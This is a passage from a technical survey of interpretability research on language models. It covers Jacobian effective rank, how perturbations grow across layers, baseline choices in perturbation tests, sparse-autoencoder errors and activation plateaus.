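Fernando and Guitchounts also examined which coordinates of the residual stream the layers amplify. They linked coordinates whose activations correlate across passages and sorted them into communities. In trained OLMo, coordinates linked to many communities caused larger responses than those linked mostly within one. The difference was significant in 24 of 32 layers, compared with 14 at training step 471,000 and none at step 0. In Llama, it was significant in 16 of 32 layers. In Gemma, 4 of 42 layers showed the same effect and 13 showed the opposite, mostly where self-alignment was low. The effects were modest, with a median of a quarter of a standard deviation in OLMo and an eighth in Llama.

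### Effective rank of the composed Jacobian

Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers gives the response of the final residual stream to a small perturbation at layer $\ell$. For Llama, with layers numbered from 0 to 31, this product is $P_\ell = J_{31} \cdots J_\ell$. Fernando and Guitchounts summarise its singular values $\sigma_i$ by the effective rank:

$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

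If $k$ singular values are equal and the others are zero, the effective rank is $k$. A matrix with singular values 3 and 0.1 has an effective rank of 1.01, because the first direction accounts for almost all of the squared gain.

In Llama, the Jacobian has an effective rank of 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. The effective rank for all 42 of Gemma's layers is 5.9. For OLMo, the product of the Jacobians of all layers has an effective rank of 326 before training and 42 after it, so the concentration is mostly learned.

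Fernando and Guitchounts kept only the 512 largest singular values for Llama and for OLMo's products, so those effective ranks could not exceed 512. The high values, 436 and 326, are therefore probably too low. The paper describes OLMo's fall as two orders of magnitude, but the drop from 326 to 42 is a factor of about eight. That description would fit a comparison with the last untrained layer alone, whose effective rank is about 4,006.

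### The Schur test

Eigenvalues of very different sizes could concentrate the response in a few directions, and so could non-normality. The Schur decomposition separates the two:

$$J_\ell = Q_\ell(\Lambda_\ell + N_\ell)Q_\ell^*.$$

$Q_\ell$ is a change to another set of perpendicular axes, $\Lambda_\ell$ is a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, and $N_\ell$ contains the entries above the diagonal. The example $A$ already has this form, and its $N$ consists of the entry 3. Neuroscientists had used the decomposition for a similar purpose. *Nonnormal amplification in random balanced neuronal networks* (2012) separates amplification due to slow dynamics from purely non-normal amplification.

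Fernando and Guitchounts averaged each layer's Jacobian over the 1,000 passages, multiplied $N_\ell$ by a constant in every layer and recomputed the product. In Llama, the effective rank was 7.1 with $N_\ell$ unchanged, 45.4 with $N_\ell$ removed and 2.5 with $N_\ell$ doubled. Removing $N_\ell$ raised the effective rank from 5.9 to 39 in Gemma and from 55.5 (the earlier calculation gave 42) to 314 in trained OLMo. Scaling $N_\ell$ made little difference in untrained OLMo. In the 2-by-2 example, deleting the entry 3 also raises the effective rank, from 1.01 to 1.85.

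Fernando and Guitchounts added two controls. When they replaced $N_\ell$ with a random matrix of the same total size, the effective rank rose to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo, so the size of $N_\ell$ alone does not produce the concentration. They say that this control preserves the eigenvalues, but adding a full random matrix generally changes them, which makes it less clean than the main test. The other control kept $\Lambda_\ell$ and $N_\ell$ but gave each layer random axes. The effective rank stayed fairly low in Llama, at 16.5, but rose to 305 in OLMo. The concentration in OLMo therefore depends on how the axes of different layers are aligned with one another, while most of the concentration in Llama does not.

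Removing $N_\ell$ is a drastic edit, since a Henrici departure of 0.91 means that $N_\ell$ accounts for 83% of the sum of squared entries. Fernando and Guitchounts edited only the matrices and did not run the language models with $N_\ell$ removed. The test identifies the source of the low effective rank, but it does not show that the models need non-normality to predict text.

### What effective rank counts

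Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions persist to the output. They interpret this as an upper limit on how many independent features a forward pass can carry from the embedding to the output.

That limit does not follow. A map that stretched seven directions by a factor of 300 and left the other 4,089 unchanged would lose nothing, but its effective rank would be 7.6. Effective rank measures how concentrated the gain is, and scaling the whole matrix does not change it. The result also depends heavily on squaring the singular values. Roy and Vetterli's version, as *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) presents it, uses them unsquared and would give about 890 for the same map.

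Scaling $N_\ell$ in the Schur test cannot make an invertible Jacobian singular. The scaling leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, and the absolute value of their product equals the product of the singular values. If some singular values grow, others must shrink, so non-normality redistributes the gain among directions.

Averaging Jacobians across passages creates a separate problem, because the average can have a different effective rank from the individual Jacobians. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem because some researchers use an averaged Jacobian to read activations. Suppose the Jacobian for one passage stretches the first axis by 3 and the second by 0.1, and the Jacobian for another passage does the reverse. Each has an effective rank of 1.01, but their average stretches both axes by 1.55 and has an effective rank of 2.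 Averaging can also lower the effective rank, because responses with opposite signs cancel. In four language models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, Ostrow and colleagues compared 768 individual Jacobians per model with their mean and found that the mean had clearly different singular values. The exact values in the Schur test may therefore not describe any single passage.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states, and gives an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the states at a given layer. This is compatible with a low effective rank, since the differences between states can be small without being zero. Small differences may still be useless in practice if rounding errors are larger than they are or later computations do not use them. The Jacobians do support the claim that a few directions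 dominate the response to very small perturbations.

### Pythia over the course of training

Farid measured the strongest stretching in each layer instead of its spread over directions. He used public training checkpoints of two small language models, Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-160M (12 layers), and included all positions of a 16-token text, so perturbations could travel between tokens. For each layer he computed

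$$\tilde\Lambda_\ell = \ln \sigma_\ell - \ln\frac{\|x^{\ell+1}\|}{\|x^{\ell}\|},$$

where $\sigma_\ell$ is the largest singular value of the layer's Jacobian and $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at all positions. Subtracting the second term removes growth that the activations share.

Averaged over layers and eight prompts, this exponent started at 0.75 in Pythia-70M and reached 2.32 by the end of training. In Pythia-160M it started at 0.59 and reached 2.17. Relative to the activation, a typical layer in the smaller model thus stretched its most sensitive direction about twofold before training and about tenfold at the end. The exponent of the last layer first fell from 0.53 to 0.22 by step 128, before all layers became more expansive.

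Farid's exponent for the full stack changed much less during training. This exponent, which does not subtract the growth of the activations, rose from 0.87 per layer to about 1.1 in Pythia-70M and from 0.45 to 0.58 in Pythia-160M. Over the 12 layers of Pythia-160M, the final value means that a perturbation in the most sensitive direction grows by a factor of about 1,000, up from about 220. In Pythia-70M, the full-stack exponent settled within the first 3% of training, while the exponents of single layers were still rising at the last checkpoint.

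The two results fit together because the most stretched directions of successive layers do not line up. Farid divides the logarithm of the actual maximum growth by the sum of the logarithms of each layer's own maximum growth. The ratio is 1 if every layer maps its most stretched direction onto the next layer's. Training lowered this ratio from 0.67 to 0.36 in the smaller model and from 0.52 to 0.22 in the larger one. With perfect alignment, the layers of trained Pythia-160M would multiply a perturbation by more than ten trillion.

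Fernando and Guitchounts also found little alignment in larger models. In Llama, the 64 leading output directions of one layer overlap with the leading input directions of the next no more than expected by chance. But in OLMo the overlap rose from 0.016 to 0.032 during training, so the decline in Pythia may not be general. Farid also used only small models and a small set of prompts.

### Growth inside a layer

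Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, looked at the parts of a layer separately. They mainly used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has 28 layers and writes out a chain of thought (intermediate reasoning) before answering. They repeated the layer measurements on Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and got similar results.

The largest singular value of the MLP's Jacobian was above 1 in every layer. The mean squared singular value, called $\chi$ in the theory of random networks, was also above 1 in all but the first few layers. In those later layers, the MLP therefore amplifies even a perturbation in a random direction, on average.

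Attention responds to a perturbation in two ways. If $Y = AXW_VW_O$ is the output of one attention head, with $X$ the vectors at all positions, $A$ the attention weights and $W_VW_O$ a fixed matrix, then

$$\delta Y = (\delta A)\,XW_VW_O + A\,(\delta X)\,W_VW_O.$$

The first term comes from the shift in attention and the second from the change in the vectors that attention mixes. Fernando and Guitchounts's single-token setting removes the first term. Jaca and colleagues found that attention rarely settled on a single token, so the first term remains. They also found that attention's largest singular value over the whole sequence exceeded 1 in every layer.

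They also found that this value grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. This growth need not come from stretching at any one position. If all $N$ tokens attend mainly to the first, a perturbation there appears at $N$ positions, so its length over the whole sequence grows by a factor of about $\sqrt N$.

Normalisation works against both blocks. For RMSNorm, the most common type, the Jacobian is

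$$J_{\text{RMS}} = \frac{\sqrt D}{\|x\|}\left(I - \frac{xx^\top}{\|x\|^2}\right),$$

where $D$ is the dimension. It removes the part of the perturbation that points along the activation $x$ and divides the rest by the root mean square of the activation's entries. If that root mean square is 10, the next block receives a perturbation a tenth as large. Singular values above 1 in the MLP or attention alone therefore do not show that the whole layer amplifies. The residual connection meanwhile carries the original perturbation past the block, including the part that normalisation removed.

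Jaca and colleagues added small perturbations to a single token's starting vector and followed them through all the layers. The perturbations grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle and shrank in the last ones. In the middle layers, their size was proportional to the initial size raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, so doubling the initial perturbation roughly doubled the response, as the Jacobian predicts. Rounding errors of about 0.0005 hid the effect of the smallest perturbations. Patching moves activations much further than these perturbations did, so the proportionality may not hold for it.

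### Divergence across generated tokens

Growth across layers takes place within one forward pass. During generation, perturbations can also make texts diverge because each chosen token becomes part of the model's next input. If the two highest logits are 12.00 and 11.99, a perturbation that changes their difference by 0.02 can switch the chosen token, and the perturbed and unperturbed runs then continue from different texts. The same perturbation would not change the token if the logits were 12 and 8. A network could therefore damp perturbations in every layer and still produce diverging texts when the top two tokens are nearly tied.

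Jaca and colleagues observed this by slightly perturbing the embeddings of a prompt and always choosing the most likely token (greedy decoding). In about 90% of cases, both runs produced the same tokens at first, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the runs separated abruptly. Exponential curves fitted these jumps poorly, so the researchers counted the tokens before the first difference instead.

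The outcome depended on how far back the model could attend. With a window of one token, no perturbation could spread and the runs never diverged. With very short windows, they diverged almost immediately. With intermediate windows, the runs stayed identical because the perturbed prompt left the window before it had changed a token. With long windows, they diverged, but later than with very short ones.

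Rounding errors can have the same effect without any deliberate perturbation. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) compares runs that differ only in batch size, the number of texts processed at once, which was either 1 or 32. The researchers selected three prompts by their logit margins. With 16-bit bfloat16 numbers, the outputs for all three prompts diverged within 4 to 14 steps, and 91 to 119 of the 128 tokens differed. With 32-bit numbers, none diverged. The same change in batch size never altered a classification label assigned with a clear margin, since a classifier does not feed its answer back into itself. In a larger test, *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) reports that checking four tokens per pass instead of generating one at a time changed 32% of 150 outputs by token 64 and 60% by token 128.

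Divergence can be smooth if the feedback is continuous. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, replaced the chosen token with a probability-weighted average of all token embeddings and kept the prompt and context length fixed. The loop either settled into repetition or became chaotic, with a positive Lyapunov exponent per generation step, depending on the temperature and on a vector added to the residual stream. In the smallest model, changing only the arrangement of the batch altered the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops but 7 of 192 repeating ones. Jones's exponents describe repeated passes through the whole model, so they are not comparable with Farid's per-layer exponents.

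## Setting up a perturbation test and choosing the comparison

The Jacobian predicts the effect of a tiny perturbation. To learn the effect of a larger one, a researcher has to change the activation, run the remaining layers and measure the change in the output. If a step of length 30 changes the output by 0.2 nats, the researcher can judge whether that is large only by comparing it with other steps of the same length. Most claims that a network treats some directions specially therefore rest on a comparison with random directions. Two such claims from 2024 weakened considerably within months, once researchers compared with more realistic random directions.

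### Straight steps and rotations

A straight step, $x_{\text{base}} + \alpha d$, usually changes both the direction of the activation and its length (its norm). To study direction alone, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotate the activation towards $d$:

$$x(\theta) = \cos\theta\; x_{\text{base}} + \sin\theta\; \|x_{\text{base}}\|\, \frac{d_\perp}{\|d_\perp\|}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle of rotation and $d_\perp$ is $d$ minus its component along $x_{\text{base}}$. The two terms are perpendicular, so the norm stays the same at every angle. The rotation moves the activation by a straight-line distance of $2\|x_{\text{base}}\|\sin(\theta/2)$.

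Suppose the activation has norm 50 and the rotation is 40 degrees. The rotated vector has a component of 38.3 along the original activation and 32.1 perpendicular to it, and it lies 2 × 50 × sin 20° = 34.2 units from its starting point. A straight step of 34.2 units in the same perpendicular direction would turn the activation by only 34.4 degrees and increase its norm to 60.6. The average typo studied in *Latent Undertow* would move this activation by 37 to 47 units, depending on the model and layer.

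Vardhan and Sai Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared the effects of changing an activation's direction and changing its norm by the same distance. In each of layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, they moved the activation at every position by a distance of 1, either by rescaling it or by rotating it in a random direction. For an activation of norm 20, this changes the length by 5% or rotates the activation by 2.9 degrees. Rotation raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) by 0.368, while rescaling raised it by 0.009.

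That result depends on the model and on the measurement. In TinyLlama, rescaling did about five times as much damage as rotation at small distances. Vardhan and Sai Teja suspect the type of normalisation, since Pythia uses LayerNorm and TinyLlama uses RMSNorm. But both types remove the overall scale of their input, so this difference does not obviously explain the reversal. Even in Pythia, rescaling did more harm to accuracy on subject–verb agreement. At a distance of 5, rescaling lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while rotation lowered it to 87.9%.

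Keeping the norm fixed when editing an activation also doesn't always disrupt the model least. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, studied seven language models and found that simple classifiers could detect concepts such as sentiment almost as well from an activation's direction as from the full vector, while the norm alone was nearly useless. Yet when they rotated activations strongly towards a concept, the models predicted ordinary text better if the norm also grew by 20% than if it stayed fixed. Norms also varied much more in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen, so a fixed norm is a more natural constraint for Llama and Qwen.

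### Layers, positions and averages

Researchers usually perturb an early layer and measure the response at a late one, because the suppression of small perturbations is clearer with more layers between them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim perturb layer 2 by default and stop measuring at the second-to-last layer, since the last layer behaves atypically. Practical limits also affect the choice. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim perturbed layer 6 of the model's 12 because earlier work had concentrated on the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for that layer.

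Perturbing every position resembles a permanent change to the model, and the effects can build up as later tokens attend to earlier ones. Perturbing one position avoids this but tests less of the model's behaviour. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mostly perturbed the last token, while Lee and Heimersheim perturbed every token.

Researchers who edit SAE features often measure step size relative to the feature's own activation. Templeton and colleagues set a feature's coefficient to a chosen multiple of its highest observed value and left the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged. They typically used multiples between −10 and 10, because values within the observed range rarely had interesting effects. At 100 times the maximum, the model tended to repeat the same token indefinitely. This scale is awkward for comparing directions because the same multiple can move the activation by very different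 distances for different features.

The response also varies between prompts. Lee and Heimersheim averaged over about 2 million tokens of web text, while Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim take the median over 30 five-token prompts. Whether one uses the mean or the median can change the apparent shape of the response. Suppose the outputs of ten prompts each jump suddenly from 0 to 1, one at every 10 degrees of rotation from 10 to 100. The mean rises steadily over the whole range, although no single prompt responds that way. The median jumps near the middle, which preserves the sudden change but hides how widely the jumps are spread.

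A researcher can record the angle at which the response crosses a threshold instead of comparing whole curves. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried one threshold for all directions. Responses in the least sensitive directions never reached it, and those in the most sensitive directions crossed it at very small angles. They then set a separate threshold for each pair of directions, at half the lower of the two peak responses.

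### What "random direction" can mean

A network's activations vary much more along some directions than others, and there is little reason to expect the network to respond to a direction in which they hardly differ. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a vision model in which a single direction accounts for 96% of the variance. The obvious way to choose a random direction, drawing every coordinate independently from the same Gaussian distribution, ignores this structure. The result is isotropic, meaning that all directions are equally likely. In 768 dimensions, an isotropic random vector has, on average, only 0.13% of its squared length along any one direction.

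A more realistic method draws vectors from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. These vectors vary most in the directions in which real activations vary most. They are still artificial, since real activations probably form clusters that a Gaussian distribution lacks. For the vision model above, almost all covariance-matched steps would point along the same line, so they would mainly test the model's response to changes along it.

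Having drawn a vector, the researcher must turn it into a direction. One option is to move from the base activation towards the new vector, which Lee and Heimersheim call a difference. Another is to draw two vectors and use the difference between them, which they call a mixture. They compared five types:

| Type | Direction | Follows the covariance of real activations | Subtracts the base activation |
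|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | random vector | no | no |
| Covariance-matched difference | matched vector − base | yes | yes |
| Covariance-matched mixture | matched vector − another matched vector | yes | no |
| Real difference | other real activation − base | yes | yes |
| Real mixture | real activation − another real activation, neither of them the base | yes | no |

The last column turned out to matter a great deal. Let $m$ be the mean activation, and write the base as $m + b$ and the target as $m + t$. A step that covers a fraction $s$ of the distance between them gives

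$$x_{\text{base}} + s\,(x_{\text{target}} - x_{\text{base}}) = m + (1-s)\,b + s\,t.$$

The step adds a fraction of the target and removes the same fraction of everything that distinguishes the base from an average activation. If $b$ and $t$ are perpendicular and equally long, the removal accounts for half of the step's squared length. In layer 6 of GPT-2 small, a step of 41 units covers half the average distance between two real activations, so it typically halves $b$.

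The same subtraction appears in terms of features. If an activation is a constant plus a sum of feature directions $d_i$ with strengths $f_i$, then

$$x_{\text{target}} - x_{\text{base}} \approx \sum_i \left[f_i(x_{\text{target}}) - f_i(x_{\text{base}})\right] d_i.$$

Every feature active only in the base has a negative coefficient, so the step weakens it. A mixture also has negative coefficients, but they belong to features of an unrelated activation, which are usually irrelevant to what the model is processing.

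Rotation only partly avoids the problem. It removes the component of $d$ along $x_{\text{base}}$, so if the mean activation were zero, rotating along $x_{\text{target}} - x_{\text{base}}$ would be the same as rotating towards the target. But if the mean is large, $x_{\text{base}}$ points mostly along $m$, and most of $-b$ remains in the direction of rotation. Every rotation also shrinks the original activation's contribution by a factor of $\cos\theta$, but this factor is the same for all directions, so it does not bias the comparison.

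### The errors of sparse autoencoders

*SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (Gurnee, 2024) compared the errors of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which reconstruct activations imperfectly, with random errors of the same size. Gurnee replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions, then repeated the run with points at the same distance from the original activations but in random directions. Over 2 million tokens, the reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence.

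Several simple explanations for the gap failed. SAEs tend to make activations too short, but shortening the activations without changing their direction had almost no effect, and restoring the norm of the reconstructions did not help. The reconstruction still had more than twice the effect of noise when Gurnee replaced the activation at only one position, so the gap did not depend on related errors accumulating across neighbouring tokens. The gap was smaller for SAEs trained on the outputs of attention blocks, whose reconstructions had 0.9 to 1.7 times the effect of noise.

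Gurnee took this as a sign that SAEs miss something that the model uses. But one reply to the post argued that if small disturbances spread over many features have little effect on a network, random noise should be harmless, while an error along a few true feature directions should do damage. Harmful errors would then suggest that the SAE had found the right directions and only got their strengths wrong. Gurnee answered that the effects should then be consistently extreme. When Gurnee compared individual reconstructions with 500 random vectors each, some were far more harmful than the noise, but many were about as harmful as the noise.

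Gurnee also raised the possibility that isotropic noise was a poor comparison. Suppose the model responds equally to all directions within a $k$-dimensional subspace and ignores the rest of its 768 dimensions. On average, only a fraction $k/768$ of an isotropic step's squared length then lies in the subspace. For small steps, KL divergence grows with the square of the step, so an error of the same length entirely within the subspace would have $768/k$ times the effect. Gurnee's ratios of 2.2 to 4.5 would correspond to subspaces of about 350 to 170 dimensions. This calculation is rough, but it shows that an unremarkable degree of unevenness in the model's sensitivity could produce the whole gap.

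### Removing a feature and doubling it

A month later, Jack Lindsey tested SAE features directly in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He trained an SAE on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. On tokens where a feature was active, he multiplied its coefficient by 0 (ablation) or by 2 (doubling) and measured how much the model's loss increased. Both edits move the activation by the same distance, in opposite directions. Lee and Heimersheim report that ablation had a much greater effect than the other perturbations, including doubling.

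Lindsey concluded that SAE features have more influence on the output than expected by chance. He called the result preliminary and noted that isotropic noise is a weak control, because SAEs learn to reconstruct activations and so probably favour the directions that matter most.

Part of the asymmetry between ablation and doubling may come from the measure he used. If a feature helps the model predict the next token, weakening it raises the loss and strengthening it lowers it, so even a network with a perfectly linear response would show that asymmetry. KL divergence from the original output, by contrast, is about the same for small steps in opposite directions. Whatever its cause, the asymmetry shows why subtracting the base activation is risky in a control, because doing so weakens all the active features at once.

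### The 2024 correction

In July 2024, Heimersheim and Jake Mendel compared two types of step from a base activation in GPT-2 small: steps towards other real activations and steps towards covariance-matched random vectors. The output began to change after shorter steps towards real activations. They had expected this from the theory that networks correct small errors, because the difference between two real activations should consist of a limited number of features, while a random step spreads over many. They also found that real activations sit on plateaus, a result that does not depend on this comparison. Covariance matching addressed the weakness of isotropic noise, but both types of step still subtracted the base activation.

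That September, Lee and Heimersheim reran the comparison with mixtures, which leave the base activation out of the direction. Both kinds of difference changed the output more than the corresponding mixtures did. With mixtures, the gap between real and covariance-matched vectors nearly disappeared, and a larger run on 15 million tokens gave the same result. Isotropic noise still had clearly less effect than either kind of mixture, so the covariance of the activations matters.

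Their explanation is that the subtracted base activation influenced the earlier result. This can't fully explain the result, since both of the original directions contained that activation. The different end points may also have contributed. A full step along a real difference arrives at an activation from another text, for which the model has a definite prediction. A full step towards a random vector arrives at a point that no text produced, and a step along a mixture does not lead to any particular activation. The earlier comparison may therefore have measured how the model responds when one activation gradually replaces another, rather than how sensitive it is to feature directions.

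The result also depends on how researchers measure the response. Lee and Heimersheim found the same ordering of differences and mixtures when they perturbed layer 2, but the gap was minimal when they measured L2 distance at layer 11 instead of KL divergence.

Gurnee's finding also changed with the choice of control. SAE reconstructions again had much more effect than isotropic noise of the same length, so the original measurement was sound. But mixtures of the same length had an effect much closer to that of the reconstructions. In layer 6, SAEs with different levels of sparsity had nearly the same effect as covariance-matched mixtures. The reconstructions were more harmful than the mixtures in some other layers and less harmful in others. Lee and Heimersheim could not say whether the SAEs, the mixtures or the layers themselves caused this variation. Most of the apparent pathology of SAE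 errors came from using isotropic noise as the control.

### Sparser codes and more influential directions

Lee and Heimersheim also used the new baselines to test SAE directions. They chose features that were inactive in the current text and added them at increasing strength. In every SAE they tried, these directions were more influential than isotropic noise. Against covariance-matched mixtures, the result varied with the SAE, especially with its sparsity. Sparser SAEs, meaning those with a lower average number of features active on a token (L0), had more influential directions.

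Sparser SAEs may find directions closer to the ones the model uses. But Lee and Heimersheim point out that these directions may simply lie closer to those in which activations vary most. Covariance-matched mixtures account for this only on average, so directions that align more strongly with high-variance axes could still outperform them. A fairer control would match each SAE direction with random directions of similar variance.

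They also tested end-to-end SAEs, which learn to preserve the model's output as well as, or instead of, the activation. At a similar sparsity of about 30 active features, the directions these SAEs found had less effect at short distances than those of ordinary SAEs, although one might expect them to be the most influential. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that end-to-end SAEs spread their directions more evenly over the space. The errors of end-to-end SAEs were also unusual. When the researchers took longer steps along the error direction, the output changed little at first and then sharply from about 50 units.

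All these results are averages from one small model. The individual response curves that Lee and Heimersheim examined were less clear-cut.

### Comparisons since the correction

SAE errors are systematic, even if on average they harm the output about as much as realistic noise of the same size. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm. Larger SAEs also mostly fail in the same contexts as smaller ones.

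Reconstruction scores need a suitable comparison too. In the vision model with one dominant direction, an SAE left 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but 34% of the variance in what *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* calls content. Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that the features predict behaviour. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at the same point in Gemma-3 1B. Their reconstruction error was almost uncorrelated (correlations between −0.11 and 0.03) with two measures of how badly their features predicted the combined effects of edits on behaviour.

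*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a partly random SAE as the control. In one version, the directions stay frozen at random values while the rest of the SAE trains. If a score measures whether an SAE has found the model's features, a fully trained SAE should do much better than this one, so the control tests the evaluation method as well as the SAE.

Newer perturbation tests have moved to larger models and to contrastive directions. A contrastive direction is the average difference between activations for two sets of prompts that differ in one concept, such as English and Mandarin versions of the same sentences. *Finding features in transformers* compares these with SAE directions and random mixtures of real activations in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B. The contrastive directions changed later activations at much smaller rotation angles than the other two, and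 SAE directions mostly behaved like the random mixtures. The ordering stayed the same with straight steps instead of rotations, with other response measures, and with perturbations at a later layer.

Some of the advantage of contrastive directions in that comparison could still come from subtracting active features. The base activations came from one of the two classes, and the contrastive direction pointed towards the other. For example, moving an English prompt's activations towards Mandarin weakens features that are active in the prompt, whereas adding an SAE feature does not.

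Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim reduce the problem by using short pieces of general web text as base activations, although English web text still shares features with the English side of a language pair. They build their strictest control the same way as a contrastive direction, but from randomly paired activations, averaging the differences within 30 pairs that have no concept in common. They call the results random-difference directions, but in Lee and Heimersheim's terms these are averaged mixtures, because the base is not subtracted. The control has the covariance of real activations and lacks only the shared concept. They use it to test whether the output is more sensitive to feature directions than to combinations of them. Even candidate features do not have more effect than isotropic noise for every prompt. In an example with two contrastive directions, wealth and gender, each had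 more effect than the noise at every angle for most of the 30 prompts, but in some cases for only 63% of them.

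## Activation plateaus and stable regions

Heimersheim and Mendel's result about perturbation directions weakened under better controls, but their 2024 post also compared starting points. In GPT-2 small, perturbing a real activation barely changed the output up to a considerable distance, while perturbing an artificial one changed it immediately. Later papers added two claims: that narrow boundaries separate these plateaus, and that the regions between the boundaries correspond to meanings. The three claims need separate evidence, though researchers often treat them as one. A network's output could be insensitive to perturbations near every real activation and still change gradually in between. A network could also have sharp boundaries even if the regions between them didn't correspond to meanings.

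### Real and random starting points

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, ran GPT-2 small on ten-token passages of web text. They perturbed the residual stream after the first of the model's 12 layers, at the last token only, and measured the resulting KL divergence in the next-token probabilities. They applied random perturbations both to activations from the passages and to Gaussian vectors with matched covariance, so the two conditions differed only in their starting points.

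The KL divergence barely changed for real activations until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, but it rose immediately for random ones. Activations at this layer have a typical length of about 56, so a 40-degree rotation moves them by about 38 units. Two real activations are on average 40 to 50 units apart. An activation can therefore move in a random direction by almost the distance between it and the activation of an unrelated passage without much effect.

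The post describes the result as preliminary and says it may show only that GPT-2 behaves oddly on activations unlike any it normally computes. Lawrence, a commenter, offered an explanation of that kind. Similar passages produce slightly different activations, and a model that predicts well must give similar outputs for them, so its output cannot change much near a real activation. Training imposes no such requirement around vectors that no text produces. Heimersheim replied that this makes plateaus unsurprising but does not explain how the network produces them. He also reported that when he perturbed the twelfth layer instead of the second, the difference between real and random activations disappeared. The difference therefore seems to arise between those layers, rather than in the final conversion of activations to probabilities.

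### How flat a plateau is

KL divergence makes the start of a response to a perturbation look flatter than it is. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and a perturbation moves the gap between their logits steadily from 4 to −4. The KL divergence is 0.07 nats a quarter of the way along, 0.60 at the halfway point, 2.0 at three quarters and 3.86 at the end. The curve begins with what looks like a plateau, even though the logits change at a constant rate. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2. The KL curve still resembled a step when they moved activations along a straight line after the last layer, where only the conversion to probabilities remains.

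The difference between real and random starting points does not depend on this artefact, because Heimersheim and Mendel also saw it in the L2 distance at a late layer. But plateaus are not quite flat when measured by L2 distance. Giglemiani and colleagues found that the distance at the final layer rises from the first step, roughly in a straight line, and bends upwards later. In steps towards other real activations, the slope took about 12 units on average to change by more than 10% from its initial value. A plateau in GPT-2 is thus a region where the slope is low and fairly steady.

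Results from newer models complicate the comparison with random activations. Finlayson and colleagues moved activations of Llama, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models around circles and measured how fast the output of a block of layers moved. The speed was low around natural activations and peaked at about 90 degrees on either side. But covariance-matched Gaussian vectors also lay in slow zones, and the speed at the activation itself did not distinguish them from natural activations. This is hard to reconcile with the immediate rise in GPT-2, although the set-ups differ. Finlayson and colleagues studied shorter blocks of layers, and in some experiments they removed all the preceding text except the beginning-of-sequence token.

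The change in an activation's length as it passes through a layer did distinguish natural activations from artificial ones. Natural activations grow moderately, while artificial ones grow less and often shrink. To shrink an activation, a layer must add a vector that points against it, which rarely happens by chance in thousands of dimensions. At the best layer of each model, growth alone separated natural from Gaussian activations with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen natural activation scores higher than a randomly chosen artificial one, so 0.5 is chance. The layers therefore do treat natural activations differently, but low sensitivity at a single point may be a poor measure of the difference.

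### Activations assembled from features

If an activation were just a sum of independent feature directions, new combinations of features should have plateaus too. Giglemiani and colleagues tested this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for GPT-2 small. A typical activation has about 21 active SAE features, and the strongest accounts for roughly half of their total strength. They replaced each active feature with another that is active about equally often, and kept the original strengths. In a more careful version, they also chose the new features so that their angles to the strongest one matched those in the real activation.

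They then perturbed real, assembled and Gaussian activations towards random vectors, and recorded how far each could move before the L2 distance at the final layer passed 20. Real activations could move furthest. The carefully assembled ones could move about as far as the Gaussian ones, and the simpler assembled ones moved least. SAE reconstructions of real activations kept their plateaus, so SAE error does not explain why the assembled activations did worse than real ones. The assembled activations are missing something about which features occur together, or how strongly. Because the threshold is fixed, the test does not show whether their plateaus are shorter or just steeper.

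Assembled activations looked more realistic as targets. In this test the researchers started from real activations, moved towards different kinds of target and located the point where the output changed fastest:

| Target | Distance to the steepest point | Share of the way to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 | 52% |
| Assembled, matching frequency and angles | 21.7 | 56% |
| Assembled, matching frequency only | 24.9 | 57% |
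| Assembled from randomly chosen features | 25.7 | 55% |
| Gaussian vector | 26.2 | 65% |

When results are measured by distance, matching the angles appears to matter a great deal, mostly because the matched targets happen to be closer. In the last column, which corrects for how far away the targets are, randomly chosen features did about as well as carefully matched ones. The paper concludes that relationships between features are important, and the plateau test supports this better than the test with targets does. All of these steps also subtract the base activation, which affects comparisons between kinds of target.

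On the path from a base activation to a real target activation, the steepest point usually fell between 30% and 70% of the distance. Giglemiani and colleagues suggest that the network processes a mixture with less than 30% of the target as if it were the base activation plus noise, and one with more than 70% as if it were the target plus noise.

### Jumps between two prompts

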